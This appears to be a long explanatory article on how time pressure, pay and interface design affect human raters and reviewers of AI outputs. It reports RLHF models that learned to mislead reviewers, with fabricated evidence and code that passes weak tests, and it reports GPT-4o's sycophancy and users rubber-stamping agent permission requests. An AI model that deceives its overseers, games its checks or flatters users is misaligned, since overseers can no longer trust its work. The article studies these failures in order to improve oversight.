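Rushed judgements could well get trained into models, but the damage depends on whether raters make the same mistakes. Errors that hurried raters make on different outputs largely cancel out over many judgements. Collecting more judgements won't remove a mistake that hurry leads most raters to make, and training can make that mistake more common in the model's own answers. Nobody seems to have compared a model trained on hurried ratings with one trained on unhurried ratings of the same outputs, so the evidence is indirect.

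### Five fast labels or one careful one

In the drift-diffusion example, a hurried reviewer was right 73 per cent of the time and an unhurried one 88 per cent. Suppose a company shows each output to five hurried reviewers and goes with the majority. If their errors are independent, so that one reviewer's mistake doesn't make another's more likely, the chance that at least three of the five are right is

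10 × 0.73³ × 0.27² + 5 × 0.73⁴ × 0.27 + 0.73⁵ ≈ 0.87.

Five fast labels are therefore about as accurate as one careful label, but in this example they take more time. A fast decision takes 0.92 units of time and a careful one 3.05, so five fast decisions take 4.6 units. If each reviewer also needs 4 units to read the output, the five fast labels take 24.6 units and the careful one takes about 7.

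Now suppose that the same 27 per cent of outputs fool every hurried reviewer. All five vote the same way each time, and the majority is right 73 per cent of the time, just like a single reviewer. Real errors are probably a mixture, as in the middle row of this table:

| Outputs that fool every hurried reviewer | One fast label | Majority of five | Majority of a very large number |
|---|---|---|---|
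| None | 73% | 87% | Nearly 100% |
| 15% | 73% | 83% | 85% |
| 27% | 73% | 73% | 73% |

Voting can also make verdicts worse. Hurried reviewers in the earlier example judged misleading outputs correctly 38 per cent of the time. A majority of five such reviewers would be right 28 per cent of the time, close to the 27 per cent for one unhurried reviewer. More votes have much the same effect as more time here, because both make the verdict more likely to match what the evidence suggests, even when that is false.

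### How training enlarges a small bias

In RLHF, many pairs of answers get only one label, so there is often no majority vote to take. The reward model averages across labels instead, because its scores must fit many similar comparisons. If random mistakes lower the share of correct choices from 88 to 73 per cent, correct answers still score higher than wrong ones, but their lead shrinks from about two points to about one point.

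Random mistakes can still make a trained model worse. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats a careless rater as someone who judges some comparisons properly and chooses at random on the rest. It cites earlier experiments in which models performed worse after training when more of the labels were random.

Shared mistakes are more dangerous because training can amplify them. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) work out how this could happen. They write about distressed raters and have no data from any, but their formulas apply to anything that pushes many raters in the same direction, which could include a deadline.

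Suppose two answers are equally good and unhurried raters choose each half the time, but hurried raters choose the more confident one 15 percentage points more often. If hurried raters supply a fifth of the labels, the confident answer's share rises by 0.2 × 0.15, or 3 percentage points, to 53 per cent. A reward model that fits this share exactly scores the confident answer higher by ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12.

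The effect of training then depends on λ, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. Ideal training multiplies the odds of the confident answer by e^(0.12/λ). With an illustrative λ of 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 3.3, so a model that gave the two answers equally often before training would give the confident one about 77 per cent of the time afterwards. Real training does not reach this ideal result exactly, and a stronger penalty would reduce the effect.

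Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not remove the bias and would add less information than it seems to. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 raters who work in groups of 200 and each give one label. If the labels within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 labels are about as informative as 48 independent ones.

It is unclear whether hurrying mainly causes random mistakes or shared ones. In Bilancini and colleagues' puzzles, a time limit mostly added mistakes that may differ from person to person, but in Swaroop and colleagues' alien task, timers led people to copy the AI's poor advice more often. Voting won't help much if several raters see the same poor advice.

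*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two public datasets and found that raters' inconsistency was systematic, with errors leaning in one direction. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of requests and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Random clicking could explain part of this, since it pulls averages towards the middle of a scale. The paper mentions that time pressure encourages snap judgements, but does not test whether it caused the inconsistency.

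### When fast labels work

Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016) make the best case for deliberately fast labelling in *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*. They showed workers a stream of images for a tenth of a second each and asked them to press a key whenever they saw, for example, a dog. The workers knew they would miss some.

Workers took about 0.4 seconds to react, and several more images had gone past by then, so a single key press could have been meant for any of several images. Krishna and colleagues showed the images to each worker in a different random order, so the wrong candidates varied between workers while the correct image, the dog, kept appearing among them. A statistical model of the delays then combined the key presses into a probability for each image.

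With five workers, 97 per cent of the images the fast method selected were correct, the same as when three workers labelled at their own pace and voted. The fast method took half a second of work per image instead of 5.1 seconds. It found only 81 per cent of the target images, compared with 96 per cent for the slow method, but using ten workers closed this gap and still took only about a fifth of the slow method's time.

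The method also worked on short articles, which averaged 105 words. Two people who saw each article for two seconds identified its topic almost as reliably as three people who each took about 14 seconds. The two found 81 per cent of the relevant articles, while the three found 94 per cent.

These tasks suited fast labelling because workers could recognise what they were looking for at a glance, and missing some examples did little harm when there were plenty more to label. Krishna and colleagues also asked people to press the key if an image did *not* contain a dog, which meant searching the whole picture to be sure. At the same speed, people caught only 31 per cent of such images. To catch 90 per cent, they needed to see each image for half a second, which made the method only twice as fast as ordinary labelling.

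Fast labels may be good enough for deciding whether a chatbot refused a request or stayed on topic. They are much less suitable for checking facts, because a reviewer has to examine the whole answer to confirm that it contains no mistakes.

Workers probably made some of the same mistakes, too. Of the images they missed, 72 per cent were unusual examples of their category. Krishna and colleagues warn that a fast method might collect many images of labradors but miss otterhounds. A reward model trained on fast labels could similarly learn little about the unusual answers that raters most need time to judge.

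Skimming could have a similar effect. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that longer texts may not always take longer to judge, because raters skim or skip parts of them. If most raters skip the same parts, such as the end of a long answer, they will all miss the errors there.

### Confident answers and hidden errors

Raters share several habits that have little to do with accuracy. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) summarises research showing that raters prefer answers that agree with the user and overestimate how factual assertive answers are. Automatic evaluators built to imitate human judgements also favour long answers.

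Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo studied assertiveness in the most detail in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023). They first had one group of crowdworkers rate language models' outputs overall from 1 to 5, while another group marked specific errors. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, so an overall score can hide them.

The researchers then used hidden instructions to make models write either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious, uncertain way. They checked 300 outputs themselves for each type of error and compared their verdicts with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers found too few factual errors overall, and missed more of them in assertive answers than in cautious ones. The researchers admit they were not strictly unbiased, since they knew what they were testing.

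Across the outputs, assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with the overall score. This may be because better answers also sound more confident. But if confidence itself raised some of the scores, RLHF would train models to sound sure of themselves. Hosking and colleagues found preliminary evidence of this. At the same quality score, Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Command, a Cohere model trained on preference scores in a different way. The models also differed in other respects, and two of the three researchers worked at Cohere.

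The experiment did not vary how long raters had, so it doesn't show that time pressure makes them more likely to be misled by confident answers. The researchers suspect that raters form a first impression of an answer and let it influence how they judge everything else about it. When they paired an answer with a request it didn't belong to, crowdworkers were more likely to mark it as factually wrong, although it was no less accurate. Hurried raters might rely on first impressions even more.

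Reward models can also have biases that raters don't share. According to *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), four reward models favored jargon and vague statements much more than people did, but favored agreeable answers about as much as people did. Slower, more careful ratings would probably not remove the biases that the reward models added.

### Reviewers with three or ten minutes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on whether training exploits reviewers' mistakes. The researchers trained small language models on two tasks, then tested whether people could still tell when the models were wrong.

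For the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the story on screen. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write and run tests. Participants in both tasks earned more money for correct verdicts.

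Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the reading task, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on the general preferences of people who compare chatbots on the website Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for the programming task. In a pilot study, reviewers usually wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

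RLHF made people approve the models' outputs more often but barely improved the outputs' correctness. The table gives the results before and after training:

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Reviewers' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
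| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only for problems the models got wrong both before and after training, so the rate didn't rise merely because the trained models failed on different problems.

Reviewers put in at least as much effort after the models were trained as before. They still used the full three minutes on the reading task. On the programs, they spent slightly longer, 558 seconds instead of 540, and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained models' mistakes were harder to catch. The models made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read and often passed the reviewers' tests while failing others. One program passed all four of a reviewer's tests but only about a quarter of the full set.

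In a further test, Wen and colleagues rewarded models only for being correct. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less. This supports their explanation that the imperfect rewards had taught the models to exploit weaknesses in human judgement.

The experiment does not show that time pressure caused the problem, because every reviewer of a given task had the same limit. The judgements behind the first row of the table came from people with no time limit, so a model can become more misleading even if nobody rushes the people whose judgements train it.

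The reviewers who then judged the trained models' answers may well have needed more time. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,800 words). Most people would need about 15 minutes to read that much, so a three-minute limit forced the reviewers to search for the relevant passage or rely on the model's argument.

Simply thinking for longer might not have helped. In the first row of the table, reviewers ended up wrong 58.5 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance and suggests that the model's arguments were misleading them. Extra time would probably have helped only if they had spent it finding the relevant passage of the story.

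### The story the models never saw

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in how Wen and colleagues had trained their models. In the reading task, the training program cut each story to a few hundred tokens. Using GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, Chandna and colleagues estimated that about 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were given only the question, the two answers and the argument, without any of the story.

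Under these conditions the model could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so there was almost nothing left to reward except persuasive argument. When the critics ran the original code themselves, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, but used a newer language model, had it reason before answering, and gave both models the full story. The newer model's accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas the older model's had stayed close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When they kept the newer model but withheld the story again, it learned little, although accuracy no longer fell as reward rose.

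In a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, because "within a limited time, real humans cannot check long reference articles". On this view, the reward model stood in for a rushed rater. The critics answer that the original paper never mentioned this choice, and that a company training a real product would treat it as a fault.

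The reply also affects what the first row of the table can be used to show about haste. According to Wen, the people who made those judgements without a time limit had not seen the whole story either, although the critics point out that they had other information. Extra time is of little use to raters who can't see the evidence. The result is still a good reason to doubt that removing a deadline would be enough, but it doesn't show how raters would do with both plenty of time and everything they need to check an answer.

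The critique makes it much less likely that ordinary RLHF would produce models as misleading as these, but it does not refute the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from these particular models. The critics repeated only one of the three setups and did not have people judge the new model's outputs. More than a quarter of its answers were still wrong, and reviewers might have found those more convincing too. The critics also found that training in the programming experiment had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not repeat that experiment.

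The critics also did not change review time. To measure the effect of haste, researchers could randomly assign raters to short or long time limits, train a reward model on each group's labels, and use each reward model to train a copy of the same language model. Experts with no time limit could then check both models' answers. If the model trained on hurried labels made more mistakes, collecting more hurried labels would show whether those mistakes came from random rater errors or from errors the raters shared.

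### Thumbs up for flattery

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) partly attributes sycophancy in ChatGPT to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

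The GPT-4o sycophancy episode is a good example of a shared preference that more data cannot remove. OpenAI's first statement on it, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. With that many people, accidental clicks should largely cancel out, but a shared preference for being agreed with would remain.

OpenAI does not blame time pressure. The feedback came from customers with no deadline rather than paid raters working against a timer. A post on OpenAI's community forum quotes the first statement as saying that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback", but this refers to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, not to how quickly they clicked. Someone could think carefully about a flattering answer and still give it a thumbs up, then regret following its advice a month later.

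The same preference also misled OpenAI when it tested the update. The small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and most of the automatic tests looked good, though none of those used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers, who spend a lot of time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well. It has since called that the wrong decision, and promised to give more weight to its testers' judgement and to block releases over problems like this even when the metrics look good.

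## How much time should a reviewer get?

A reviewer should get enough time to read the output and make the checks that could change her verdict. For many rating tasks, that takes more than five minutes. After those checks, each extra minute adds less, and may add nothing if she is tired or loses money by taking longer. Evidence from patent offices and hospitals, where professionals make the same kind of judgement for years, supports this better than the best-known experiments do.

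### Patent examiners and radiologists

A US patent examiner reads an application, searches for similar earlier inventions, and grants or refuses the patent. Each time the Patent Office promotes an examiner, it expects her to spend fewer hours on each application. For artificial intelligence applications, an examiner at pay grade GS-7 gets 45.1 hours and one at GS-14 gets 23.4. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications and compared each examiner with herself at earlier grades. Between GS-7 and GS-14, an examiner's grant rate rose by 18.6 percentage points, or by 10.3 points in an analysis that controlled for years of experience. Examiners also searched less and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long to prepare.

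Nobody randomised the promotions, but the obvious alternative explanations don't fit the evidence well. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so senior examiners probably did not get better applications. Examiners also receive pay rises without losing hours, and grant rates did not climb steadily with those rises. Rates jumped at each promotion and fell again if the examiner stayed in the grade long enough.

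The last two promotions also let examiners sign off decisions without a senior colleague, which complicates the comparison. But in the analysis that separated out experience, the grant rate had already risen by 6.6 points before either of those promotions, while the allotted hours had fallen by 39 per cent. Less time very probably caused more grants, though the size of the effect is uncertain. According to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* (2019), the two researchers argue that doubling examination time would lower the overall grant rate by 19 points. That is close to the higher of their two estimates, so it may be optimistic.

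Hurried examiners err towards granting partly because the law requires them to grant a patent unless they can state a reason for refusal, and granting needs almost no justification. The data don't show whether examiners also became worse at telling good applications from bad ones. Frakes and Wasserman found that inventors whose US patents came from promoted examiners were less likely to also win protection in Europe and Japan. But that would happen even if examiners had only lowered their standards, because the extra grants would go to weaker applications. A rating form can create the same bias. If a reviewer has to write a paragraph to reject an answer but only click to approve it, a short timer favours approval.

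In *Increasing Speed Of Radiology Interpretations Increases Interpretation Errors* (Sokolovskaya, 2015), the lead researcher discusses a pilot study that tested time pressure more directly. Five radiologists each reported on 12 abdominal CT scans at their normal speed and 12 of similar complexity at twice that speed. They made 6 major misses in 60 reports at normal speed and 16 in 60 at the faster speed. The researchers set the pace and randomly assigned the scans, so the study supports a causal claim better than the patent data do. But the sample is so small that the true increase in the rate of major misses could be anywhere from about 3 to 30 percentage points, if we treat the reports as independent. Sokolovskaya wants a larger study at several hospitals, with a more typical mix of cases.

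Observational studies of radiologists often find a weaker link between speed and errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (2020) describes a two-year study at a London teaching hospital in which speed seemed to matter less than other human and technical factors. Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* explains that specialists who know a type of scan well may be both faster and more accurate. Such studies mostly compare speeds that radiologists chose, so a fast expert could still miss more if her hospital told her to double her pace.

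### A time budget

Suppose a rater has to compare two answers of 500 words each. At about 250 words a minute, she needs four minutes to read them. Checking five facts at a minute each brings the task to nine minutes, before she writes any comments. A five-minute timer therefore lets her read the answers but not check them. That may be enough if she only has to judge tone.

The same arithmetic shows what more time would achieve. Suppose the two answers contain 20 checkable claims, one of which is false. The rater might check them in random order or start with those that look most doubtful. For the last column, suppose the false claim is among the five most doubtful half the time, among the next five a quarter of the time, and among the last ten a quarter of the time.

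| Time allowed | Claims she can check | Chance of finding the false one, random order | Chance of finding it, most doubtful first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 9 minutes | 5 | 25% | 50% |
| 14 minutes | 10 | 50% | 75% |
| 24 minutes | 20 | 100% | 100% |

A rater who starts with the doubtful claims gains 10 percentage points for each minute between five and nine, 5 points for each minute between nine and 14, and 2.5 points for each minute after that. Longer review has diminishing returns, as it did in the drift-diffusion model.

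A minute per fact is sometimes too little. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* describes a training example in which raters had to judge Bard's advice on doses of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. Someone without medical training might need several minutes to find a reliable source and work out whether the advice suits the patient. Rushing this kind of review is also a bad idea because a wrong dose could do far more harm than a wrong film date.

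### The hundredth item

Anyone who sets a time budget per item assumes that the reviewer is as alert for the hundredth item as for the first. *Fatigue in radiology*, a review of research, describes a study of ten trainee radiologists on shifts of more than ten hours. Major discrepancies between their preliminary reports and the final ones occurred in 2 per cent of cases in the last two hours, compared with 1 per cent earlier. A study of 2.9 million examinations also linked long shifts and heavy workloads to more major discrepancies. Fatigue is a plausible cause, but cases might also be harder during busy or late hours.

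The decline may start much sooner than the tenth hour. In *Computed tomographic colonography*, a study of seven radiologists reading colon scans, a scan's place in the sequence made a difference over as many as five successive scans. The researchers find this hard to explain without fatigue, though they can't rule out that radiologists read urgent scans first.

Users of AI agents may review far more items than a radiologist does. An agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code carries out programming tasks by running commands, and in some settings it asks the user to approve each one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* quotes an earlier figure of 93 per cent. Neither figure proves that users are careless, because most commands are harmless.

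In a more informative experiment, commissioned by Anthropic, a research vendor hired 1,053 testers who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

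The testers were not risking projects of their own, and Anthropic was comparing them with an automatic check that it wanted to make the default. Part of the decline may also have occurred because the testers who clicked fastest were more likely to reach 50 requests. Still, a fall from 17 to 5 per cent within one session is large, and it happened without any reported deadline.

These figures suggest an extreme response bias. If the testers refused harmless commands as rarely as ordinary users refuse requests, 3 per cent of the time, their d′ would be *z*(0.97) − *z*(0.864), or about 0.8. That would mean they could tell dangerous commands from harmless ones to some extent but approved nearly everything. If telling them to be stricter removed this bias but left d′ the same, they would catch about 65 per cent of dangerous commands but also refuse about 35 per cent of harmless ones.

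Participants caught more in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), where they supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. When they had to decide on each action separately, they approved 40 per cent of the actions that went beyond what the agent should have done. But each participant saw seven such actions, while each of Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command, and reviewers who rarely see errors have less reason to keep looking for them.

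In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 34 per cent said they had become less careful over time and 21 per cent said they approved requests by default. One interviewee, imagining a deadline three hours away, said, "I'm not going to read anything."

More time would not improve the review of some requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Eighty involved users who had switched on automatic approval, and 31 involved requests that didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but the file can contain anything. The user would have to open it to make an informed decision.

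A growing workload can also reduce review without any change in the official time limit. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that set out to double its programmers' output with AI. Proposed code changes rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of changes that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

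Lighter human review did no obvious harm to the company. The share of changes that only undid earlier ones fell slightly, which he and his colleagues regard as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they warn that such measures miss many defects. Automatic reviewers had also taken over part of the work, so the study can't isolate the effect of lighter human review.

The same thing may be happening elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects on GitHub. Code changes with signs of AI use were less likely to get a formal review from another person, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the data by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for much of it.

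### Pay as a time limit

Paying raters by the item can rush them even without a timer. At $1.25 per comparison, a rater who spends five minutes on each earns $15 an hour. If she takes the nine minutes that reading and checking require, she earns $8.33 an hour, or 44% less.

Hourly pay removes this penalty, but managers can bring it back by counting items. Patent examiners are salaried, yet the Patent Office checks their output against a quota every two weeks. Jackson-Artis, the rater who had to enter chemotherapy details, told The Guardian that her employer first put quality ahead of quantity and set no time limit. Days later, she said, supervisors were asking why she had spent an hour on one task.

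Neither pay rule prevents fatigue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends moving reviewers between tasks, including some they do without AI. A company could also limit the number of items each person reviews in a session. Limiting only the hours would work poorly when one person approves ten requests an hour and another approves a hundred.

### Fixed, minimum and flexible times

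A fixed limit makes costs predictable, but it suits only items of similar length and difficulty. The Patent Office varies its allowances by field. An examiner at grade GS-7 gets 45.1 hours for an application in artificial intelligence and 19.7 for one in compound tools. But apart from two hours added for every application in 2010, these allowances have hardly changed since 1976. If a rating company sets a time limit when a project starts, the limit could become outdated much sooner, because a new model may write answers twice as long as the old one did.

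A minimum time prevents instant clicking, but it can't make anyone think. In drift-diffusion terms, a reviewer who has already reached her threshold has made up her mind and only waits out the remaining time. In Bilancini and colleagues' experiment, many people still gave the tempting wrong answer after the one-minute wait. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested several ways of presenting a language model's advice. Some made people spend much longer on the advice, but spending longer did not necessarily go with better decisions about when to follow it.

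Recorded time can also include time when nobody is reviewing. At the company that He and colleagues studied, code changes labelled as AI-written took about 20 per cent longer than other changes to get from first human review to acceptance, though they went through no more rounds of revision. The researchers think work was piling up because reviewers were short of time.

Self-pacing lets reviewers spend less time on easy items and more on hard ones. Experienced Claude Code users seem to do something like this. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, they approve fewer steps individually but interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual. But people can't always tell when they need more time, as Frederick's bat-and-ball puzzle showed.

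Reviewers may also spend their extra time on items where it helps little. Swaroop and colleagues cite a study in which people labelling medical text took longer when the AI's suggestion was wrong but were still less accurate on those items. Self-pacing would work better if reviewers could skip, without losing pay, any item they can't judge.

Giving more time to items that are difficult, or where a mistake would do serious harm, is probably the best of these policies. It need not increase the total review time. If 80 per cent of items are short and take three minutes, the other 20 per cent can have 13 minutes each, and the average is still five. In the study by Salerno and colleagues, 77 per cent of the programmers said they already look more carefully at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges.

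The company would need to identify difficult items in advance. Length, the number of checkable claims and disagreement between earlier raters are all reasonable signs of difficulty. For an agent's actions, it also matters whether the user can undo them. But a difficult item deserves more time only if the reviewer can use that time. Otherwise the company should send the item to someone who knows the subject.

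### Testing a time limit

A rating team can test how its time limits affect its ratings by using items with known answers. Experts with no deadline would first decide which outputs are correct. The incorrect ones should contain mistakes the model actually makes and be about as common as in ordinary work. If half the test items were wrong, raters might become suspicious and look stricter than they usually are.

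The team would then randomly assign raters to limits of, for example, five, ten or 20 minutes, and let another group set its own pace. Each rater should keep the same limit, because people in the alien experiment by Swaroop and colleagues kept working quickly after their timers were gone. All groups should get the same hourly pay. The platform should shuffle the items for each rater so that the team can compare early and late judgements without confusing fatigue with difficulty. It should also accept late answers and mark them as late, since discarding them would hide some of the harm from time pressure.

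Here are some invented results for a team that pays $15 an hour and whose model is wrong 20 per cent of the time:

| | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs approved | 85% | 87% | 88% |
| Wrong outputs approved | 45% | 23% | 14% |
| d′ | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Cut-off *c* (below zero is lenient) | −0.46 | −0.19 | −0.05 |
| Right verdicts | 79% | 85% | 88% |
| Pay per item | $1.25 | $2.50 | $5.00 |
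| Cost per correct label | $1.58 | $2.94 | $5.71 |

The cost per correct label is the pay per item divided by the share of verdicts that are right. The shortest time limit easily has the lowest cost on this measure, but a rater who approved everything unread would also do very well, because they would be right 80 per cent of the time and cost almost nothing. The measure is useful for comparing two methods that are about equally accurate, but it doesn't account for the harm that wrong labels do.

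To take that harm into account, the team has to estimate what a mistake costs. Moving from five minutes to ten adds $1.25 per item and prevents six errors in every hundred items, so the extra time is worth paying for if the average error costs more than about $21. Moving from ten to 20 minutes adds $2.50 per item and prevents fewer than three errors per hundred, so the average error would have to cost more than about $96 to justify the expense. On these figures, five minutes might be enough for judging jokes, while medical advice would justify 20 or more.

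The test needs enough raters to detect differences that matter. Each group would have to make about 620 independent judgements of wrong outputs for the test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the false positive rate from 30 to 23 per cent. But judgements by the same rater are correlated. If each rater judges 20 wrong outputs and the correlation is 0.1, each group would need about 1,800 judgements, which would take 90 raters. For a difference as large as the one between five and ten minutes in the table, ten raters per group would be enough.

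The team can also use the results to help decide what to change. If d′ rises with the time limit, raters are using the extra minutes to find evidence. If only the cut-off moves, clearer instructions might have the same effect for less money. If neither changes, the team should look at what raters know and what they can check before paying for more time.

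## Which interface designs make reviewers more accurate?

The best-supported designs make reviewers think about an item before they see the AI's answer, or make the answer quicker to check. Adding a delay is less reliable and can change how good an answer seems. Rating forms can direct attention to mistakes, though the evidence for including any particular question is mostly indirect. In most of the experiments, people used an AI's advice to do their own task, which is closer to approving an output than to scoring two chatbot answers.

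### Thinking before seeing the AI's answer

In medicine, checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt doctors before they accept a first impression as the diagnosis. Researchers call such steps cognitive forcing. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions of it on 199 Americans. For each pictured meal, participants had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a similar-tasting replacement that had less, choosing each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but for a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and suggested replacing a different one.

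Some interfaces immediately showed the AI's suggestion with an explanation. The cognitive forcing interfaces required people to make their own decision before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient, meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
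| Followed the AI to the wrong ingredient, meals the AI got wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy people lost by seeing a wrong suggestion. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show which works best.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, apparently because forcing also made people reject some good advice. Based on the averages, when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient for about 72 per cent of meals if they saw its suggestion immediately, and for about 67 per cent with forcing. If following the AI counts as approval, d′ rose from about 0.2 to 0.5, and people also became less lenient.

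On these rough figures, forcing would raise overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about a fifth of the time. If the AI got five answers in 100 wrong, people would catch about one more mistake but reject about five more right answers. That could still be worthwhile for a reviewer whose job is to catch mistakes, but not for someone who just wants the right answer.

People rated the forcing designs as somewhat more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64 without forcing) and were slightly less keen to use them often (3.62 compared with 3.78, which could be chance). Across all the designs with AI, the more people liked and trusted an interface, the fewer of the AI's mistakes they caught. A company that chose its review software by asking reviewers which version they preferred could therefore end up with the one that makes them less accurate.

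Buçinca and colleagues also warn that forcing mostly benefits people with a high "need for cognition", meaning those who enjoy demanding thought. The evidence for this varies by task. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of right ingredients by nearly the same amount in both groups, from 8 to 29 per cent among people who enjoy thinking and from 9 to 26 per cent among the rest. The groups differed in the harder task of also finding the best replacement, where the first improved from 2 to 11 per cent and the second went from 3 to 6 per cent, which could be chance. Only the people who enjoy thinking liked the forcing designs significantly less.

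Swaroop and colleagues found, in their experiment with alien patients, that asking people to answer before seeing the AI's answer also limited overreliance under time pressure. A rater can't write her own 500-word answer before judging a chatbot's, but she could work out the result of a calculation, or note two or three things that a good answer must contain, before reading the model's answer.

### Starting alone with ten minutes or thirty

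Thinking alone first may be a bad use of time under a tight limit. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026), 393 people played city councillors deciding whether to accept a polluting company's offer to clean up the water. They had either 10 or 30 minutes to read seven documents, some biased or irrelevant, and write an essay defending their decision. In an earlier pilot, people without a limit took an average of 20 minutes.

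Some participants could use a chatbot that had all the documents, either throughout, only in the first third of the time, or only in the last third. The essays earned points for valid arguments, references to documents and judgements about which documents to trust, and lost points for errors and repetition. These are the average scores:

| Access to the chatbot | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
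| First third only | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third only | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People who had the chatbot from the start did best when given ten minutes, but those who began alone did best when given 30. The reversal is well supported (p < 0.001 for the interaction), but the separate comparisons are less certain. At ten minutes, both groups that started with the chatbot clearly beat the group that got it late, but they did not clearly beat the group that never had it. At 30 minutes, no two groups differed significantly. When the groups are pooled, the two that began alone scored about 1.2 points higher at 30 minutes than the two that began with the chatbot, with a standard error of about 0.4. This rough calculation, which is not one of the researchers' own tests, suggests that early access did some harm.

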